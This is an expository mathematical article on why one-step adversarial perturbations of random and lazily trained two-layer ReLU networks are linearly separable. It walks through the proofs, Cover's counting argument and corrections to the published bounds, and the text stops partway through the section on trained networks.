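# Linear separability of one-step adversarial perturbations in the neural tangent kernel regime

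## What are one-step adversarial perturbations, and when is a set of them linearly separable?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network gets it wrong. In image classification, the usual setting, the network takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a class, such as "cat" or "truck", and a change too faint for a person to notice makes it return a different one. Biggio and colleagues described such inputs in 2013, and Szegedy and colleagues did so in 2014. The adversarial perturbation is the small vector that the attacker adds to the input. A one-step perturbation takes the least computation to make. The attacker computes a single gradient of the loss, which measures how badly the network does on an input, and moves the input along that gradient.

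Researchers have mostly studied perturbations one at a time, and asked why this perturbation fools the network on this input. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, asked what all the perturbations of a data set look like together. They took one perturbation per data point, attached the point's true label to it, and treated the result as a data set in its own right. For a two-layer network with random weights, and for one whose training has hardly moved the weights, they proved that a single hyperplane very probably sorts these perturbations by label. (A hyperplane is the flat boundary that a linear classifier draws: a line in the plane, a plane in ordinary space.)

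In the conference version of the same paper, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) used an untrained ResNet-18, a common image network, to make perturbations for photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. They plotted the perturbations with t-SNE, a method that draws similar vectors close together on a page. Perturbations from the same class clustered, even though each one depends on its own input and on a complicated function. A t-SNE plot distorts distances, so it can suggest a pattern, but showing that a flat boundary exists requires a definition and a proof.

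### The plain step and the signed step

Let the loss on input x with true label y be ℓ(x, y). The attacker wants the point with the highest loss inside a ball of radius ε around x. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a small perturbation r changes the loss by roughly the inner product ⟨g, r⟩. The r that maximizes this inner product depends on how its size is measured. With Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm), r should point along g. With the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change in each coordinate separately, every coordinate should move by ε, up or down according to the sign of the matching entry of g.

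The second recipe, ε·sign(g), is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. The two recipes can give quite different vectors. For g = (3, −0.1), the plain step moves thirty times as far along the first coordinate as along the second, while the signed step moves equally far along both.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the stronger, slower attack. It takes many small steps, and whenever a step leaves the ball, it moves the result back to the nearest point inside. In their multi-step experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value of a pixel change by at most 8 on its 0–255 scale.

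Their theorems concern the plain step,

x_adv = x + η∇ₓℓ(x, y),

with a step size η of order 1 and no sign. The naming in the two versions of the paper is confusing on this point. In the 2022 preprint Zhang and colleagues write down the plain step but call it FGSM, and speak of an "FGSM-style" algorithm. In 2023 they call the same formula single-step PGD. The later name is the better one as long as the ball is Euclidean: pulling one step back into such a ball shortens it without turning it, and a smaller η would have done the same.

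### The two-layer model

The network in the theorems is

f(x) = aᵀσ(Wx).

The input x is a vector of d numbers. The matrix W has m rows, one for each hidden unit, where m is the network's width. The function σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative numbers to zero. The vector a holds one readout weight per hidden unit, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted label, +1 or −1.

Before training, random initialisation draws each entry of W independently from N(0, 1/d), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and each entry of a independently from N(0, 1/m). All inputs have length √d. These choices keep the values inside the network at a steady size as d and m grow. Each entry of Wx has variance 1, about half the hidden units are active (positive) on any given input, and the output f(x) has variance of about one half.

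To attack the network one needs the input gradient, the gradient of f with respect to x:

∇f(x) = WᵀDₓa.

Here Dₓ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is active on x and a 0 for each that is not. The input gradient is the sum, over the active units, of each unit's row of W multiplied by its readout weight. It depends on x only through which units are active, because W and a are the same for every input.

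The loss is the logistic loss, ℓ = −log s(yf(x)), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. The derivative of −log s(z) is −(1 − s(z)), so the chain rule gives the perturbation:

r = −(1 − s(yf(x))) · y · ∇f(x).

The factor 1 − s(yf(x)) is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. It lies strictly between 0 and 1, so it scales the perturbation without reversing its direction. The factor is about 0.12 for a correctly classified input with yf(x) = 2 and about 0.88 for a misclassified input with yf(x) = −2. The direction depends on the label and the gradient of f with respect to the input. For a point labelled +1, the perturbation runs against the gradient and lowers f, while for a point labelled −1 it follows the gradient and raises f. The product −(1 − s(yf(x)))·y is the last-layer error, which is the predicted probability of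 class +1 minus the correct value (1 for label +1, 0 for label −1). The perturbation is proportional to this error times the input gradient.

These perturbations are small relative to the input. At random initialisation the input gradient has length about 0.7, and the factor multiplying it is one half where the network's output favours neither class, so r has length about 0.35. An input with as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072) has length √3,072, or about 55. With η = 1, the attack moves the input by about 0.6 per cent of its length.

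### Random, lazy and feature-learning networks

How the weights change from their random initialisation during training depends a good deal on the network's width and the scale of the initial weights. In a very wide network, each weight needs to move only a little for the output to change a lot. With m = 10,000 hidden units, for example, a typical readout weight has a size of about 0.01. If the value entering each active unit shifts by 0.01, a hundredth of its usual size, and every shift pushes the output in the same direction, the output moves by about 0.4, which is comparable to its spread at initialisation. Training can fit the data with such shifts while leaving nearly every unit much as it started.

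When the weights θ stay this close to their starting values θ₀, the network behaves like its first-order expansion in the weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇_θ f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩.

The approximation is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the input, which is why attacking it is not trivial. The inner product of the weight gradients at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and it measures how far a training step on one input moves the output on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the NTK in 2018 and showed that it stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinite width. Training under these conditions is called the NTK regime, or lazy training. The alternative is feature learning, in which the weights move far enough to change the network's internal representation, so that hidden units come to respond to new patterns.

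St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found experimentally that as a network widens, the change in any single hidden unit vanishes, but the combined change across the last hidden layer does not. They concluded that the division into lazy and feature-learning networks may be too simple. Either way, the useful quantity for the theorems on perturbations is the distance the weights have moved.

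### Four points in the plane

Zhang and colleagues define separability as follows. Vectors r₁, …, rₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, each +1 or −1, are linearly separable if there is a vector v with

⟨v, yᵢrᵢ⟩ > 0 for every i.

The separating hyperplane consists of the vectors at right angles to v, so it passes through the origin. Equivalently, the set is linearly separable if reflecting every vector with label −1 through the origin puts all n vectors strictly on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. This is somewhat stricter than the usual condition for a linear classifier, whose boundary need not pass through the origin, but adding a coordinate equal to 1 to every original vector removes the difference.

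For example, the points (2, 1) and (1, 3), labelled +1, are linearly separable from the points (−1, 2) and (−3, 1), labelled −1. The vector v = (1, 0) works because the signs of the points' first coordinates match their labels. The vertical axis separates the two classes.

If the labels alternate as +1, −1, +1, −1, no v separates the points. The second point is the sum of the first and the third, (1, 3) = (2, 1) + (−1, 2), so any v with a positive inner product with those two also has a positive inner product with the second, but its label requires a negative one. Of the 16 ways to label the four points, exactly 8 are separable, namely those in which the label changes at most once going around the fan.

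Replacing the plain step with the signed step can make separable perturbations inseparable. For example, if two perturbations labelled +1 are (3, −1) and (−1, 3), they are separable because the vector v = (1, 1) has inner product 2 with each. Taking the sign of each entry gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which point in opposite directions, so no hyperplane through the origin has both on the same side. A proof for plain steps therefore does not automatically carry over to FGSM. Zhang and colleagues note that the sign operation would destroy the Gaussian structure their argument relies on, and they study that case only by experiment.

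### When is separability surprising?

If n is at most d, any n linearly independent vectors in d dimensions are linearly separable however they are labeled, because the n equations ⟨v, rᵢ⟩ = yᵢ always have a solution v. We would therefore learn almost nothing about adversarial attacks from finding a hyperplane that separates 100 perturbations in 3,072 dimensions.

The engineer Thomas Cover worked out where this stops, in a paper of 1965 that became the standard reference. The count is already in a technical report of the year before, Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, where he credits the underlying proof to the geometer Schläfli. The condition on the points is that they be in general position, meaning that any d of them (or all of them, if there are fewer) are linearly independent. In the notation of Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in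 *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, adapted to n points in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

C(n, d) = 2 · Σ binom(n − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1,

where binom(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects out of n − 1. For the four points in the plane this gives 2 · (1 + 3) = 8, as found by hand.

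The proof adds one point at a time. Suppose a new point is added to n points that have a separable labelling. If some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, tilting it slightly can put the point on either side, so both labels are possible. If none does, every separating hyperplane has the new point on the same side, so only one label is possible. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through the new point removes one degree of freedom, so C(n, d − 1) of the labellings allow both labels. Hence C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1), and applying this recurrence repeatedly gives the formula.

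The probability that a random labelling is separable is C(n, d) divided by the number of possible labellings, 2ⁿ. It equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d − 1 heads. This is 1 when n ≤ d and, by symmetry, exactly one half when n = 2d. In high dimension, the probability drops steeply around n = 2d. With d = 100, a random labelling of 150 points is almost always separable, while a random labelling of 250 points is separable less than once in a thousand times. Cover therefore took 2d as the natural capacity of a linear classifier, which is two random patterns for each adjustable weight.

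CIFAR-10 far exceeds that capacity. It has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, about 16 per dimension, and each perturbation has as many coordinates as its image. If 50,000 points in general position are each randomly given one of two labels, the chance that they are linearly separable is less than 1 in 10^10,000. Even with 10,000 points, the number of images in two CIFAR-10 classes (about 3.3 per dimension), the chance is below 1 in 10^300.

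Real data tend to concentrate on low-dimensional structures, where the general position assumption usually fails. Häberle and Bölcskei prove that points spanning only r dimensions have at most C(n, r) separable labellings. In the two-layer model, every input gradient is a combination of the m rows of W, so if the network has fewer hidden units than input dimensions, the perturbations span at most m dimensions. Random labels then become hard to separate at 2m points or sooner, rather than at 2d.

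The ratio of points to dimensions also affects how tightly the labelled points constrain the classification of a new one. With fewer than about 2d randomly labelled points in high dimension, a new point is almost always ambiguous, meaning that some separating hyperplanes put it on one side and some on the other. Häberle and Bölcskei give the probability of this, for points in general position, as C(n, d − 1)/C(n, d). At CIFAR-10's ratio, this is about 1 in 15. So if 50,000 perturbations are separable, their labels constrain the hyperplane tightly, and it is reasonable to test whether it also separates perturbations that were not used to find it.

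There is an obvious objection to using Cover's count as a yardstick, which is that the label of a perturbation is anything but random. The attacker used y to compute r. But the label cancels from the condition for separability. Since y² = 1,

yr = −(1 − s(yf(x)))∇f(x),

and because the factor in brackets is positive, the perturbations are separable exactly when all the input gradients lie strictly on one side of a single hyperplane through the origin. This happens to be the case that Wendel solved in 1962, in a theorem that Cover quotes: scatter n points at random on a sphere in d dimensions, and the chance that some hemisphere contains them all is again C(n, d)/2ⁿ. The yardstick therefore survives the objection, with random directions in place of random labels. If the input gradients at 50,000 images pointed in unrelated directions, no hyperplane would have them all on one side. In the two-layer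 network they have W and a in common, and only the set of active units differs from one input to the next.

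## Why are the perturbations of a randomly initialised network linearly separable?

To separate the perturbations, it is enough to find a vector u that has a positive inner product with every input gradient and set v = −u. Zhang and colleagues take u to be the fixed shared direction Wᵀa, which is the sum, over all m hidden units, of each unit's row of W times its readout weight. For every input x, the input gradient WᵀDₓa is the same sum taken only over the units that are active on x.

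Let b(x) be the part that the inactive units contribute, so that

Wᵀa = ∇f(x) + b(x).

About half the units are active on any given input, so ∇f(x) and b(x) have about the same length. They come from different rows of W and different readout weights, and two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Their sum, Wᵀa, is therefore at about 45 degrees to each of them. Another input divides the units differently, which changes ∇f(x) and b(x) but not their sum, so the new gradient is also at about 45 degrees to Wᵀa.

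### The statement of the theorem

Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues turns this picture into a guarantee for a whole data set. Take n inputs of length √d. With probability at least

1 − 3Cn(e^(−c₁d) + e^(−c₂m))

over the random draw of W and a, the vector v = −Wᵀa satisfies ⟨v, yᵢrᵢ⟩ > 0 for every i. The numbers C, c₁ and c₂ are positive constants whose values the theorem leaves open.

Because the labels cancel, the guarantee holds even for random labels. The vector v does not depend on the data, so the same hyperplane also separates perturbations of unseen inputs. The number of perturbations, n, appears only as a factor multiplying terms that shrink exponentially, so it can grow exponentially with the smaller of d and m before the guarantee fails. Vectors in random directions, by contrast, stop being separable near n = 2d.

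In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) had already described this vector as a direction in which an attacker could step from any input.

### Treating the active units as coin flips

The quantity to control is

T(x) = ⟨Wᵀa, ∇f(x)⟩ = aᵀWWᵀDₓa,

and the theorem holds if T is positive at all n inputs. The difficulty is that W appears three times, twice openly and once inside Dₓ, because W decides which units are active. Zhang and colleagues begin with a simplified model in which it appears only twice. They replace Dₓ by a diagonal matrix D whose entries are independent fair coin flips, 0 or 1, unrelated to W and a.

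The mean of T is ½. Each row of W has squared length 1 on average, and different rows are uncorrelated, so WWᵀ averages to the identity matrix. The mean of T is therefore the mean of aᵀDa. This is a sum of m terms, each with mean 1/m (the variance of a readout weight) times ½ (the probability that the unit is active).

To find the variance, we first fix a and D and let only W vary. Let p = ‖a‖² be the total squared readout weight and q = ‖Da‖² the part from active units. The d columns of W are independent, and column k adds the product ⟨wₖ, a⟩⟨wₖ, Da⟩ to T. The two factors are jointly normal with mean 0, variances p/d and q/d, and covariance q/d. Their product has a mean equal to their covariance and a variance equal to the product of their variances plus the square of their covariance. Summing over the d columns, T has mean q and variance (pq + q²)/d.

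Now let a and D vary as well. The mean of q is ½ and its variance is 5/(4m). The average of pq is ½ + 1/m, and the average of q² is ¼ + 5/(4m). The total variance is the variance of q plus the average of (pq + q²)/d:

Var T = 5/(4m) + 3/(4d) + 9/(4md).

Zhang and colleagues give the variance as 5/(4m) + 1/d + 2/(md), which is too large by (1 − 1/m)/(4d). Overestimating the variance can only weaken the bounds that follow from it, so the error doesn't invalidate them.

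At CIFAR-10's dimension (d = 3,072) and with m = 4,096 hidden units, T has a variance of 0.00055 and a standard deviation of 0.023, so its mean of ½ is about 21 standard deviations above zero. If T were approximately normal, its smallest value over 50,000 training images would be around 0.4.

### Why the variance is not enough

By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a random quantity differs from its mean by t or more is at most its variance divided by t². With t = ½, the probability that T is negative at a given input is at most 0.0022. By the union bound, the probability that T is negative for at least one input in a data set is at most the sum of the probabilities for each input. For 50,000 inputs, this gives a bound of 110, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

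The Chebyshev bound stays below 1 only up to about 450 inputs. Zhang and colleagues note that this argument requires d to be much larger than n, so it covers only the case where separability is unsurprising. To cover larger n, they need the probability of a negative T to fall exponentially in d and m, so that it stays small when multiplied by n.

Their appendix gets there by splitting T along the same line as the square above:

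T = ‖∇f(x)‖² + ⟨b(x), ∇f(x)⟩.

The main term is the squared length. The cross term is the inner product of the active and inactive parts, and it can be negative. The argument has three steps, each of which fails with exponentially small probability.

1. The active units carry a fair share of the readout weight. More than a quarter of the units are active, except with probability e^(−m/8), and then q very probably exceeds 1/8. Its typical value is ½, so this is a generous allowance.

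2. The gradient is not too short. For fixed a and D, the gradient has d independent normal entries of variance q/d. The sum of the squares of d standard normal numbers falls below d/2 with probability less than e^(−d/11). (The appendix prints m in place of d here.) Otherwise the main term is larger than q/2.

3. The cross term is not too large. It is a sum of d products, each of two independent normal numbers. Such products have heavier tails than a normal number, but the tails still fall off exponentially, and Zhang and colleagues use a version of Bernstein's inequality made for this case, from Vershynin (2010), *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*. It keeps the cross term below q/4 in size, except with probability 2·exp(−cπ²d/960).

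The last line of the appendix needs a correction. Zhang and colleagues bound the cross term by 1/32 and subtract it from a main term of at least 1/16. But their argument bounds the cross term by q/4, which is at most 1/32 only if q is at most 1/8, and their first step shows that q is larger than 1/8. At the typical value q = ½, the bound on the cross term is 1/8, which is larger than 1/16. Keeping q in both bounds until the end fixes this. The main term exceeds q/2 and the cross term is smaller than q/4 in size, so T exceeds q/4 and therefore 1/32, as the paper concludes.

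The c in the third step is an absolute constant, but Vershynin gives no value for it. At d = 3,072 the exponent is about 32c, so the union bound over 50,000 inputs drops below 1 only if c is larger than about 0.36. The proof therefore shows that the failure probability falls exponentially, but it doesn't give a numerical bound for a network of a given size.

### The active units depend on the weights

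In the real network, the coin flips depend on W. The entries of Wx are independent normal variables with mean 0, so each unit is still active with probability one half, independently of the others. But backpropagation to the input uses the same W, and the coin-flip calculation left out this dependence.

That step can give a badly wrong result. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) gives the example of a network with a quadratic activation ½z² and a readout weight of 1 on every hidden unit. Its output is ½‖Wx‖² and its input gradient is WᵀWx. If one replaces Wᵀ by an independent copy, the gradient averages to zero. The true gradient averages to a nonzero multiple of x, because WᵀW is on average a multiple of the identity. The step fails here because the readout weights do not average to zero. In Zhang and colleagues' network they do, but one still has to prove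 that the dependence between Wᵀ and W is harmless.

Yang (2020) proved in *Tensor Programs III* that, for any architecture, the hidden values of a randomly initialised network become independent of its weights, in the sense of random matrix theory, as the widths tend to infinity. Yang makes no claim about trained weights. This limit supports the coin flips as an approximation, but the union bound needs a failure probability at a finite width, which the limit does not give.

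Zhang and colleagues instead use a technique called Gaussian conditioning. They take it from Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, who developed it to study what one gradient step does to the output of a random network. It relies on the fact that Dₓ depends on W only through the m numbers h = Wx. Split W into what it does along x and what it does at right angles to x:

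W = (1/d)hxᵀ + W(I − xxᵀ/d).

For a Gaussian matrix, these two pieces are independent. Fixing h therefore fixes the set of active units but leaves the distribution of the perpendicular piece unchanged, so one could redraw that piece without changing any probability. The set of active units depends on the matrix along only one of the d dimensions.

For the ReLU network, this describes the input gradient exactly. Its component along x has length |f(x)|/√d, which is about 0.013 at CIFAR-10's dimension. The rest is a Gaussian vector orthogonal to x, with length about 0.7. Bubeck and colleagues use the same projection away from x to show that the gradient of a random network is very unlikely to be short.

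Applied to T, the split gives

T = (1/d)(aᵀh)·f(x) + aᵀW̄W̄ᵀDₓa,

where W̄ is the perpendicular piece, written as a Gaussian matrix with d − 1 columns. It is independent of Dₓ, so the coin-flip argument applies to the term that contains it and bounds that term below by 1/32. The other term is small. The factor aᵀh is the output that the network would have without its ReLU, and f(x) is its output with the ReLU. Both are of order 1, so after division by d their product usually adds only a few ten-thousandths to T when d = 3,072.

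To make this rigorous, Zhang and colleagues show that the term is smaller than 1/64 with high probability, which leaves T above 1/32 − 1/64 = 1/64. They bound the probability of failure over the data set by n(e^(−m/7) + e^(−d/256)). At d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, n·e^(−d/256) is about 0.3, which is too large to support the theorem's claim of "high probability". The lemma behind this term also has a factor of 4 in front of the exponential. Including it raises the bound to about 1.2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

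The weakness comes from the choice of 1/64 and can be fixed in one line. T only has to be positive, so the term can be as large as 1/32. With that threshold, the bound becomes 4n·e^(−d/128), which is less than 1 in 100,000 for the same d and n.

Conditioning also explains why the proof handles one input at a time. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) gives the general rule that a Gaussian matrix remains Gaussian after conditioning on its products with several vectors. But each further linearly independent vector fixes W along one more dimension, and d of them determine W completely. Here d is 3,072, and 50,000 images can easily include that many linearly independent inputs, so conditioning on the whole data set at once would leave no randomness in W. The union bound avoids this because it needs only the failure probability at each input separately.

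### An exact calculation for one input

For a ReLU network with symmetric readout weights, a shorter argument gives explicit numbers. Both Wᵀa and ∇f(x) depend on W and a only through the products aᵢwᵢ, where wᵢ is the i-th row of W, and the set of active units. We can write aᵢwᵢ = |aᵢ|w′ᵢ, where w′ᵢ = sign(aᵢ)wᵢ. Since the sign of aᵢ is independent of wᵢ, w′ᵢ has the same Gaussian distribution as wᵢ. Given w′ᵢ and |aᵢ|, the two signs of aᵢ are equally likely and put wᵢ on opposite sides of the hyperplane orthogonal to x, so unit i is active on x with probability 1/2.

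So each unit is active with probability 1/2, independently of the other units and of everything else that enters T. At any single input, T therefore has exactly the same distribution as in the simplified model, including the mean and variance computed above. This argument does not apply to the quadratic network whose readout weights all equal 1, because that network has no random signs.

The chance of a negative T now follows from the square. For fixed readout weights and a fixed set of active units, ∇f(x) and b(x) are independent Gaussian vectors. Given the gradient, the cross term is a normal number with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖∇f(x)‖·‖(I − D)a‖/√d. For T to be negative, this number has to fall below −‖∇f(x)‖². Using the standard bound on the normal tail and averaging over the length of the gradient, one finds

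P(T ≤ 0) ≤ ½·φ^(d/2),

where φ is the fraction of the squared readout weight that sits on inactive units.

This fraction is close to one half. If it were exactly one half, the bound at d = 3,072 would be about 10^(−463). But the fraction varies from draw to draw, with a standard deviation of 0.014 at m = 4,096, and the rare draws with a large φ dominate the average. Including them raises the bound to about 10^(−274). The total failure probability over 50,000 inputs is still below 10^(−250), and at width 100,000 it is below 10^(−400). The theorem therefore holds at realistic sizes, although the constants in the published proof are too loose to show it.

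### The angles between gradients

The shared direction Wᵀa has length about 1, and an input gradient has length about √½. Their inner product is about ½, so the cosine of the angle between them is ½/√½, or about 0.71. The angle is therefore about 45 degrees, as in the square, and all the input gradients lie close to the surface of a cone around Wᵀa. Unrelated random directions in 3,072 dimensions would typically be within a degree or two of perpendicular to Wᵀa, and about half of them would have a negative inner product with it.

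How far apart two gradients are on this cone depends on the angle θ, in radians, between their inputs. On average, only units that are active on both inputs contribute to the inner product of ∇f(x) and ∇f(x′). A unit is active on x if its row of W lies within 90 degrees of x. The row's projection onto the plane containing x and x′ is equally likely to point in any direction. The unit is active on x when this direction falls in one half-circle and on x′ when it falls in another, and the two half-circles overlap on an arc of length π − θ. A unit is therefore active on both inputs with probability (π − θ)/(2π), which *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) proves with the same geometric argument.

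Each gradient has a squared length of about ½, so dividing by ½ gives the cosine between the two gradients:

cos ∠(∇f(x), ∇f(x′)) ≈ 1 − θ/π.

The right-hand side is the simplest of the arc-cosine kernels. *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (Cho and Saul, 2011) studied these similarity measures as models of very wide random networks. At the sizes used above, the actual cosines scatter around this value by a few hundredths.

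| Angle between inputs | Cosine between gradients | Angle between gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.99 | 6° |
| 30° | 0.83 | 34° |
| 60° | 0.67 | 48° |
| 90° | 0.50 | 60° |
| 180° | 0 | 90° |

The gradients of nearby inputs are further apart than the inputs themselves. Rotating an input by one degree rotates its gradient by six degrees, because even a small movement switches some units on and others off. Cho and Saul describe the same effect in the kernel, where the squared distance between two mapped inputs grows in proportion to the distance between the inputs rather than to its square. At the other end of the table, opposite inputs activate complementary sets of units, so their gradients are the two sides of the square and sum to exactly Wᵀa.

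The gradients of unrelated inputs therefore have a cosine of about one half, and the cosine is close to zero only when the inputs are nearly opposite. Raw images have no negative pixel values, so any two are at most 90 degrees apart, and their gradients should be within about 60 degrees of each other.

One can also find a separating hyperplane without knowing the weights. If all the gradients have positive inner products with one another, then their sum has a positive inner product with each of them. This remains true if each gradient is first multiplied by a positive number, and −yᵢrᵢ is such a multiple of ∇f(xᵢ). So the average of the vectors −yᵢrᵢ, which can be computed from the perturbations and their labels alone, is normal to a separating hyperplane. This is why an ordinary linear classifier trained only on labelled perturbations can separate them easily.

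### The inputs have to come before the weights

The theorem fixes the inputs and then draws the weights at random. Montanari and Wu also assume that x is a fixed vector and only the network is random. A collection of photographs satisfies this condition because nobody chose the photographs based on the random weights in W.

Someone who sees the weights before choosing the input can make T negative. If m = d, the rows of W are linearly independent, so Wx = h has a solution for every h, and any chosen set of hidden units can be activated by some input. T is the sum of aᵢ⟨wᵢ, Wᵀa⟩ over the active units, and this term is negative for about a quarter of the m hidden units. An input that activates only those units has a negative T, so the linear classifier with weight vector −Wᵀa misclassifies the input's perturbation.

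Even so, the perturbations of this network remain separable, by a different vector. Every input gradient is a sum of some of the m vectors aᵢwᵢ. If all m vectors lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, so does every input gradient, for any number of any inputs. When m is at most d, such a hyperplane exists if the rows are linearly independent and no readout weight is zero. When m is larger than d, it exists with probability C(m, d)/2ᵐ by Wendel's theorem, because the vectors aᵢwᵢ point in independent random directions. For m = 4,096 and d = 3,072, the probability that no such hyperplane exists is below 10^(−230).

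In a network with fewer than about 2d hidden units, the perturbations are separable because there are few hidden units relative to the number of dimensions. The relevant count in Cover's formula is m, not n. Theorem 3.1 adds an explicit separating vector for these networks, but separability itself does not depend on the theorem. For CIFAR-10, the changeover comes at a width of 6,144. In much wider networks, the vectors aᵢwᵢ point in all directions, so no hyperplane has them all on one side. Separability then depends on each input activating a mixed half of the units, which the theorem establishes for inputs chosen independently of the weights. Training breaks this independence because it adjusts the weights to the same inputs that the attacker then perturbs.

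## Does separability survive training that stays close to initialisation?

For trained networks, Zhang and colleagues keep the separating vector from before training, −Wᵀa, which depends only on the initial weights. The random-network theorem covers those weights, and if training barely changes the input gradients, their inner products with Wᵀa stay positive. Because the trained weights depend on the data, the proof uses bounds that hold for every set of weights within a small distance of the initial ones. These bounds apply to whichever weights training reaches, as long as the network can fit its data without its weights moving further than that distance.

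### The borrowed convergence result

The distance comes from Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, who proved that gradient descent fits any data set without duplicate inputs if the ReLU network is wide enough. Zhang and colleagues adapt the result to their two-layer network. If the width m is at least d times some polynomial in n, gradient descent very probably finds weights W* and a* with average loss at most ε and

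‖W* − W‖₂ ≤ 1/√m and ‖a* − a‖ ≤ 1/√m.

The first norm is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector.

The original theorem differs from this version in several ways. Allen-Zhu and colleagues keep the input and output layers at their random initial values and train only the layers between them, so their smallest network has two hidden layers. They remark that the result extends to training all layers. Their main theorem uses the squared loss, and a later extension covers cross-entropy. In their width condition, d is the number of outputs, whereas Zhang and colleagues use d for the input dimension.

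The most important difference is the radius. For a network with one output, the original bound on the movement is of order

n³ · log m / (δ√m),

where δ is the smallest distance between two inputs, each scaled to length 1. The adapted version keeps 1/√m and drops the factor in front of it.

The original condition also requires widths far beyond those used in practice. The required width grows as n²⁴, and that factor alone is about 10¹¹³ for 50,000 images. Allen-Zhu and colleagues say that they did not try to tighten the powers, and that most of them come from a worst-case treatment of the kink in the ReLU.

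### The trained gradient, term by term

Theorem 3.6 of Zhang and colleagues concerns a network whose trained weights satisfy the adapted result. It asserts that v = −Wᵀa still separates the perturbations of all n inputs, with probability at least

1 − Cn · exp(−Ω(m/log² m) − cd),

where C and c are positive constants and Ω(·) hides another. Because the exponent adds the two terms, the printed failure probability is smaller than the one for the random network, which cannot be right because the proof relies on the random-network theorem. The argument supports a sum of two separate exponentials, one in m/log² m and one in d.

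To prove the theorem, write the trained weights as W + ΔW and a + Δa, and let ΔDₓ record which hidden units have switched on or off for input x. The inner product that has to be positive is

⟨Wᵀa, ∇f*(x)⟩ = aᵀW(W + ΔW)ᵀ(Dₓ + ΔDₓ)(a + Δa).

Multiplying this out gives eight terms. One is the inner product T(x) before training, three contain a single change, and four contain two or three changes.

| What changes | Term | Published size |
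|---|---|---|
| Nothing | aᵀWWᵀDₓa | above 1/32 |
| Hidden weights | aᵀW(ΔW)ᵀDₓa | order 1/√m |
| Active units | aᵀWWᵀ(ΔDₓ)a | 1/log m |
| Readout weights | aᵀWWᵀDₓ(Δa) | order 1/√d |

The bound for the hidden weights is the product of the length of Wᵀa (about 1), the factor by which ΔW can stretch a vector (at most 1/√m), and the length of Dₓa (about 0.71). The bound for the readout weights is a similar product. W can stretch a vector by a factor of up to about 2√(m/d), and multiplying this by the 1/√m that a moves gives about 2/√d. Zhang and colleagues do not derive bounds for the terms with several changes, but say that similar bounds apply.

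If m and d are large enough, the three corrections are smaller than 1/32 and the sum is positive. With natural logarithms, however, 1/log m falls below 1/32 only when m exceeds e³², or about 8 × 10¹³ hidden units. At CIFAR-10's dimension, 2/√d is 0.036, which is larger than 1/32. These requirements are strict mostly because 1/32 is a loose bound. At the sizes used earlier, the smallest T over 50,000 images is around 0.4, which is a fairer comparison for the corrections.

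### A lemma for square matrices

The bound for the active units needs repair. Zhang and colleagues take two facts from Allen-Zhu and colleagues: at most m/log² m units switch on or off, and |aᵀWWᵀu| ≤ 2‖u‖ for every vector u with at most that many nonzero entries. The lemma behind the second fact is for m by m weight matrices, but here W is m by d, with m much larger than d.

The inequality fails for such a tall matrix. Let u equal WWᵀa on any k hidden units and zero elsewhere. Then aᵀWWᵀu equals ‖u‖², so the inequality would require ‖u‖ to be at most 2. Each entry of WWᵀa is about 1/√d in size, so ‖u‖ is about √(k/d), which exceeds 2 once k is larger than 4d. With k = m/log² m and d = 3,072, this happens at widths above about three million, and the convergence result needs far larger widths.

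The correction from switched units is no obstacle to the theorem once the units are counted more carefully. A unit can switch only if its input changes by more than the input's own magnitude. The smallest change that switches k units therefore acts on the k whose inputs are closest to zero, and its squared length is about k³/(2m²). If the spectral norm of ΔW is at most 1/√m, the inputs to the hidden layer change by a vector of length at most √(d/m), so at most about (2md)^(1/3) units switch. Ignoring logarithms, their contribution to the inner product is at most k/√(md), which is of order (md)^(−1/6). For d = 3,072 and ten million hidden units, that is about 0.02.

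### The stated radius is too small to fit the data

The missing factor in the radius is a more serious problem. If both layers move by at most 1/√m, we can bound how much any output changes.

The hidden layer's output on x is the vector σ(Wx), which has length about √(m/2). Moving the readout weights by 1/√m changes f(x) by at most (1/√m)·√(m/2), or about 0.71. Moving the hidden weights changes the vector Wx by at most √d/√m. The ReLU cannot enlarge this change, and a has length about 1, so f(x) changes by at most √(d/m). The total is

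|f*(x) − f(x)| ≤ about 0.71 + √(d/m),

plus a negligible term for both changes together. The width condition makes √(d/m) tiny, so what remains is about 0.71.

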